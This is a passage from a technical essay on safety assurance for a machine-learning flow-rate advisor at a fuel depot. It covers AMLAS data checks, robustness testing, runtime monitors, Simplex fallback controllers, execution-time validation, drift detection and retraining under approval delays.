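Next, the depot writes down the operating domain. It might cover petrol and diesel, fuel temperatures from −10 to 35 °C, one or two pumps running, and a gauge that agrees with the flow meter to within 5 centimetres. An unlisted condition would invalidate this part of the case. At Buncefield, for instance, the pipeline flow rose without the supervisors' knowledge.

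Under AMLAS, developers check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevance is the depot's main problem, since its archive contains no fills above 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The developers would need a simulator for faster fills and would have to show that its differences from the real tank don't matter. Hawkins and colleagues warn that wear and sensor noise are very difficult to simulate. The depot could check the simulator by running real fills at full speed and stopping them at 10 metres, where a mistake would be harmless.

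To check whether the data are complete, developers can count the records for each combination of conditions. An AMLAS example about road signs has 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The tank is easier to check because two fuels, four seasons, two pump arrangements and ten bands of level make only 160 combinations, and a count would show which ones have no records.

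Accuracy depends on the gauge, since unlogged failures like Buncefield's would leave false levels in the archive. Developers can look for false levels by comparing each recorded rise with the volume through the flow meter. Balance matters because filling at full speed becomes dangerous in the last 80 centimetres, which are only about 5% of a fill that starts at 2 metres.

The developers use one set of data to train the model and a second to test it. Other people compile a third set, the verification data, by looking for realistic ways to make the model fail. They keep this set hidden from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to get those particular cases right without fixing the general weakness that caused the failures.

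During training, the developers log why they chose a type of model, which settings they tried and how each candidate scored on their own test. A reviewer can use the log to check whether they tried so many candidates, say 200, that the best score may be due to luck. The log is less helpful for repairs, because it is hard to know what to change in a learned model when it fails a test.

AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. If the depot's supplier used reinforcement learning instead, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) offers an adapted version, though its running example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without colliding with anything.

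### Verification and the wish to succeed

People who didn't develop the model verify it, using at least one test or proof for each requirement. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000 by testing alone, they would need about 30,000 fills without a dangerous recommendation, which would take this depot 300 years. A simulator could supply those fills sooner. For a small network, they might also prove that every recommendation satisfies the inequality for all gauge readings in the operating domain, but the proof wouldn't show that a recommendation is safe when the gauge reading is wrong.

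Hawkins and colleagues leave two weak points for others to work out: how to show that the test set-up represents the real plant, and how to show that the mathematical model used in a proof represents the learned model and its surroundings.

A more general objection is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because the people who write one want it to succeed and tend to look for evidence in its favour. A safety case with 34 pieces of evidence can still be reassuring and wrong, as was the safety review at Texas City that dismissed the possibility of an overfill.

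The hidden verification data are a partial remedy, since the people who compile them are supposed to try to break the model. The depot could go further and have an outside reviewer write down, before any tests are run, what result would disprove each claim. If the reviewer can't think of such a result for a claim, the planned tests are unlikely to reveal much about it.

### The Confiance.ai robustness procedure

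AMLAS requires a robustness test but does not specify its details. A procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners, can supply them. Awadid and Robert describe its steps in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*. Engineers first state how far the model's behaviour may deviate under a disturbance of a given strength. They then choose a tool, apply the disturbance to the test data and compare the results with those on undisturbed data.

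Suppose the depot allows a gauge error of 10 centimetres to change the recommended rate by at most 100 cubic metres an hour on average. If the measured change is 90, the model passes. If it is 600, the engineers stop and report a failure. If it is only slightly over the limit, at 120, they can reduce the error until the model passes, perhaps at 8 centimetres. This shows how much error the model tolerates, but the report should make clear that the model still fails the original requirement. Awadid and Robert also suggest reducing the error almost to zero, whatever the limit, to show how the change in the rate grows with the error.

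The procedure compares the model with itself, so a model that always recommends full speed would pass with a deviation of zero. The depot therefore also needs the separate performance requirement.

Awadid and Robert report trials on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection, but the detailed results are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many models failed or whether a company rejected one. The only outcome they describe is that companies' feedback improved the tools, including AIMOS, which compared Renault's weld-inspection models. According to Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a human operator always does Renault's weld inspection, for legal reasons.

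Most of the disturbances that Awadid and Robert list, such as dead pixels or blur from a vibrating camera, apply to images. The programme's tool for time series has only one noise function, so the depot would probably have to write its own tests for a drifting or stuck gauge.

### Limits on the model's output

In the last stage of AMLAS, developers predict the errors the model is likely to make in service, and engineers design the plant to stay acceptably safe when those errors occur. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) also emphasize the safety of the whole system in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, arguing that good benchmark results for one model don't show that the system around it is safe.

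The simplest design is a hard bound, here a cap of 1,200 cubic metres an hour on the pumps. It works even if the gauge is wrong, but it is slow. Filling the tank from 2 to 19.52 metres would take 7.3 hours, compared with 3.8 hours if the pumps ran at full speed up to 18.72 metres and at half speed after that.

A separate level switch could recover most of the lost time. If it started the slowdown at 19.12 metres, the flow would be down to 1,200 by 19.52 metres, even with a faulty gauge. But the depot would then depend heavily on the switch, which would need to meet SIL 3 if the gauge read dangerously low once a decade.

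The depot could also lower the trip to 19.84 metres, the alarm to 19.44 and the normal fill level to 19.04. Each level would then allow its full response time even at 2,400 cubic metres an hour. The depot would lose 240 cubic metres of storage, or 2.4% of the tank, but no part of the overflow argument would depend on the model. This may well be the best of the three options.

A rate limit restricts how quickly the output can change. If each recommendation could raise the flow by at most 300 cubic metres an hour, one wild output would do little harm. The limit should apply only to increases. If it also applied to decreases, the flow would take 15 minutes to fall from 2,400 to 1,200 in steps of 300, and the level would rise 90 centimetres in that time.

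### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor can compare the model's inputs with its training data and trigger a fallback when they look unfamiliar. Checking each input separately isn't enough, because ordinary values can form an impossible combination. Take the flow into the tank and the rise in level over five minutes. Let z₁ and z₂ be their distances from their averages, in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between them. A common measure of unfamiliarity, the Mahalanobis distance *d*, is then given by

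d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose ρ is 0.98, since the level normally rises faster when more fuel flows in. If the flow and the rise are both one standard deviation above average, *d* is about 1. If the gauge sticks, so that the flow is one standard deviation above average and the rise is one below, *d* is 10. Neither value is unusual by itself, but the monitor would flag the pair immediately.

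The monitor would miss a gauge that reads a constant half metre low, because the level would still appear to rise at the normal speed. If the gauge had read low throughout the training period, even a monitor that checked the level itself would treat the error as normal. A monitor can miss the same errors as the model whenever the two use the same sensors or archive. The depot can reduce the problem by giving the monitor different information, such as readings from a second level sensor or a manual measurement before each fill.

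The National Academies committee points out that designers also have trouble anticipating how novelty will enter a system's operating domain, which makes it hard to collect data for testing a monitor. False alarms are easier to estimate. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 normal inputs and checks one every five minutes, a depot with 100 fills a year, each lasting 3.8 hours, would average four or five false alarms a year.

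Some monitors rely on the model's own confidence. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), one such method estimates a model's accuracy from its predicted probabilities, which works only while those probabilities are well calibrated. Concept shift makes them wrong, and the method then typically overestimates performance when a warning is most needed.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

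The Simplex arrangement pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A checker lets the capable controller run the system and hands over to the simple one when safety is at risk. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit the idea to their co-author Lui Sha and add a step in which the learned component gets a second chance. For the tank, with the gauge at 19.00 metres, their switching rule would work like this:

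1. The model proposes 2,400 cubic metres an hour.
2. The checker adds ten minutes of filling at 8 centimetres a minute and gets 19.80 metres. This is above 19.52, so it rejects the proposal.
3. The checker sends back the highest rate that would pass. The tank has 52 centimetres left for ten minutes, which allows 5.2 centimetres a minute, or 1,560 cubic metres an hour.
4. The model proposes 1,500. The checker gets 19.50 metres and accepts.
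5. If the second proposal had failed too, or had come too late, the simple controller would have set the flow to 1,200.

In the older version, the checker goes straight from step 2 to step 5.

Bansal and colleagues prove that this rule always produces a safe action under three assumptions. The checker must never approve an unsafe action, the system must operate within the limits for which engineers verified it, and there must always be a safe action that leads to a state with another safe action. The proof is short, because the rule can only produce either the safe fallback or an action that passed the check. In the example, the level would be 19.25 metres after five minutes at 1,500, and a slowdown started then would end by the time the level reached 19.50 metres, so the fallback would still work at the next check.

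A tank can meet the last assumption because reducing the flow makes it safer. Many processes have no such quick safe state. At Texas City, reopening the outlet valve was the right action, but at first it made matters worse. Suppose a chemical reactor must stay below 200 °C, and can keep heating up by 1 °C a minute for 20 minutes after full cooling starts. The checker has to switch to the simple controller before the reactor reaches 180 °C. If the reactor normally runs at 185 °C, the learned controller would never be used. The engineers would need faster cooling, a lower operating temperature, or a fallback that can run the reactor safely at its normal temperature.

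### What the safety layer costs

Bansal and colleagues used simulated cars to measure the downside of a cautious safety layer. In their earlier design, a conventional detector uses laser measurements to find obstacles that the learned driving software has missed, and stops the car. But the detector can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also stops the car for some obstacles that aren't in the way.

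The new design gives the safety layer the lane boundaries found by the learned software. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores any others. The researchers made the driving software miss a stationary obstacle by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road. They ran each design ten times in each of two situations.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
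|---|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Earlier Simplex design | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The earlier design prevented every collision but also abandoned nine of ten harmless trips. The new one completed six of those nine and still prevented every collision. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither design completed a route, because the simulation ended once the car stopped.

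The researchers tested the second-chance step separately in another simulator, because their driving software couldn't accept instructions to plan again. There the car completed 29 of 39 routes, usually by changing lanes before it had to brake. Nobody has yet tested both improvements together.

Using learned outputs in a safety layer is risky, and Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the output neither feeds into nor depends on the function that the layer protects. For the tank, this would rule out a checker that used the same learned level estimate as the model making the recommendation, because an error in that estimate could make both wrong.

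Lane and obstacle detection satisfy this rule because neither uses the other's output. But they use the same camera and laser data, and in this experiment the same neural network, so low sun or dirt might disable both. If both fail, let f₁ be the chance that the lane error causes harm, f₂ the chance that an unchecked obstacle error does, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The chance of harm is then

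earlier design: f₁
new design: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃
learned software alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂.

With f₁ at 0.2 and the others at 0.5, these come to 20%, 40% and 60%. The guarantee doesn't cover double failures in either design, so the proof still holds, but the new design is less safe in this case. Bansal and colleagues also assume that every sensor works and that obstacles don't move. A tank gauge that reads half a metre low would violate the first assumption.

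### Checking again just before the valve moves

A recommendation that is safe when the model makes it can be unsafe by the time it takes effect. Suppose the model recommends full speed when the tank level is 18.70 metres and the tank is filling at half speed. The operator is busy and accepts the recommendation 12 minutes later, when the level has reached 19.18 metres. Five minutes at full speed would then raise it to 19.58 metres, past the level at which the flow should already have slowed.

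*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the execution gap. Its example is a planner that decides to restart a conveyor just before an operator pauses it to clear a jam. In the paper's system, each command carries a time limit and the plant conditions it depends on, and a program checks both again before releasing the command. The depot's command could expire after one minute and require a level below 18.72 metres.

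The location of this last check matters most. D'Agati and colleagues tested several locations on industrial control software and small computer boards. When the check used a copy of the controller's data, there was always a gap between the check and the command taking effect, and the check missed pauses that arrived from a few to over 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Only a check inside the controller, as part of the cycle that carried out the command, closed the gap.

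Even that could miss a pause that the operator had already cancelled. The conveyor would be available again, but someone might have moved the parts on it. To catch this, the researchers gave the controller's data a version number that goes up with every change. Each command includes the version number it relies on, and the controller refuses the command if the number has changed. A single number for the whole plant worked badly because unrelated changes could cancel every valid command. Separate numbers for the data each command uses avoided this.

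For a tank whose level rises 8 centimetres a minute, 100 milliseconds hardly matter, and the simple expiry time would provide most of the protection. That gap matters more for a robot or a press. D'Agati and colleagues say their results come from a prototype and don't certify safety. The check confirms only that the stated assumptions still hold, so a false gauge reading would pass it.

### Detecting drift

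Even a model that was safe on its first day may become less accurate as the plant changes. Some drift detectors watch the inputs, some watch the model's uncertainty, and others watch its errors. An error-based detector can be very simple. Suppose the depot's model also predicts how far the level will rise, with an average error of 2 centimetres. After each fill, the detector takes the latest average error *e* and updates a running total:

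new total = max(0, old total + e − 2.5).

In normal operation the total stays near zero. If the error rises to a steady 3 centimetres, each fill adds 0.5 to the total, and an alarm set to sound above 5 goes off on the 11th fill. If the error rises to 4 centimetres, the alarm goes off on the 4th fill.

This works only if someone learns the right answer soon enough. Staff at the depot see the actual rise within minutes, although a faulty gauge can make that answer wrong. Laboratory results for checking a soft sensor may take a day, and a forecast of pump failure may take months to check. Monitors that don't need the right answer are faster but can miss the problem. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation with mental-health data in which none of the monitors gave a reliable signal while the model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

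### Retraining when approval takes a month

The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on recent data. Simonetto's 2024 thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, compared 17 strategies for deciding when to retrain. The motivating case was a model that the bank BGL BNP Paribas uses to help decide whether to accept or refuse transactions. The bank typically learns the correct decision for a transaction after 10 days and needs another 28 to check and install a new model, so the most recent training example is 38 days old when the new model enters service.

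Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues count 16 strategies in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*. They replayed more than a million of the bank's transactions with and without the delays, using a substitute model because the real one was too sensitive to share. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

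Without delays, the best strategy used a detector called Page-Hinkley, which works much like the running total above, and scored 0.5909. With the delays, Page-Hinkley settings were among the best for only one number of retrainings, and a different detector, HDDM-W, came first with 0.5871. The researchers estimate that this small difference corresponds to more than 1,000 transactions. Ignoring the delays exaggerated the benefit of retraining by up to 40%.

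More retraining wasn't always better. The drift detector HDDM-W retrained the model 32 times and did better than the best fixed schedule, which retrained it 136 times. Using all the available data was also worse than using only the latest 400,000 transactions.

Another experiment used a public dataset on whether electricity prices would rise or fall. With the bank's delays, no retraining strategy did better than leaving the original model alone. With delays of one day for the answers and nine for installation, retraining helped, but only when the model was retrained at least 12 times. A plant can't simply copy the bank's best strategy, since its data and delays will differ, but it can run the same test by replaying its own records with its own delays.

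Getting answers faster doesn't always help either. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) examines a system that can retrain a model, alert a person or return to an earlier version. Removing the delay in getting answers raised the system's overall score by 1,796 points on one group of datasets but lowered it by 21,179 on another.

The old model normally stays in service while a new one is being prepared, as *When to Retrain* (2026) assumes in its experiments. A safety-related model could therefore keep giving advice for a month after it is known to be out of date. During that time, the depot could limit the flow to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. It should also rule out a faulty gauge before retraining.

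AMLAS requires the deployment stage to be repeated for every update, and new data or a new model would also mean returning to the earlier stages. The depot would repeat the robustness tests, then run the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks without acting on the new model's recommendations. The hard bound, the level switch and the simple controller don't change with the model, so the evidence for them remains valid. This is a strong practical reason to base as much of the safety case on them as possible.

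The hidden verification data become less reliable with reuse, however. Each time a model fails, its developers learn something about the cases it failed on, and after a dozen updates they may have fitted the model to the test. The depot therefore needs fresh cases for each approval. It also needs to control when updates happen. Lee and colleagues point out that outside suppliers can change a model without the system owner's control, so the depot's contract should forbid any update it hasn't approved.
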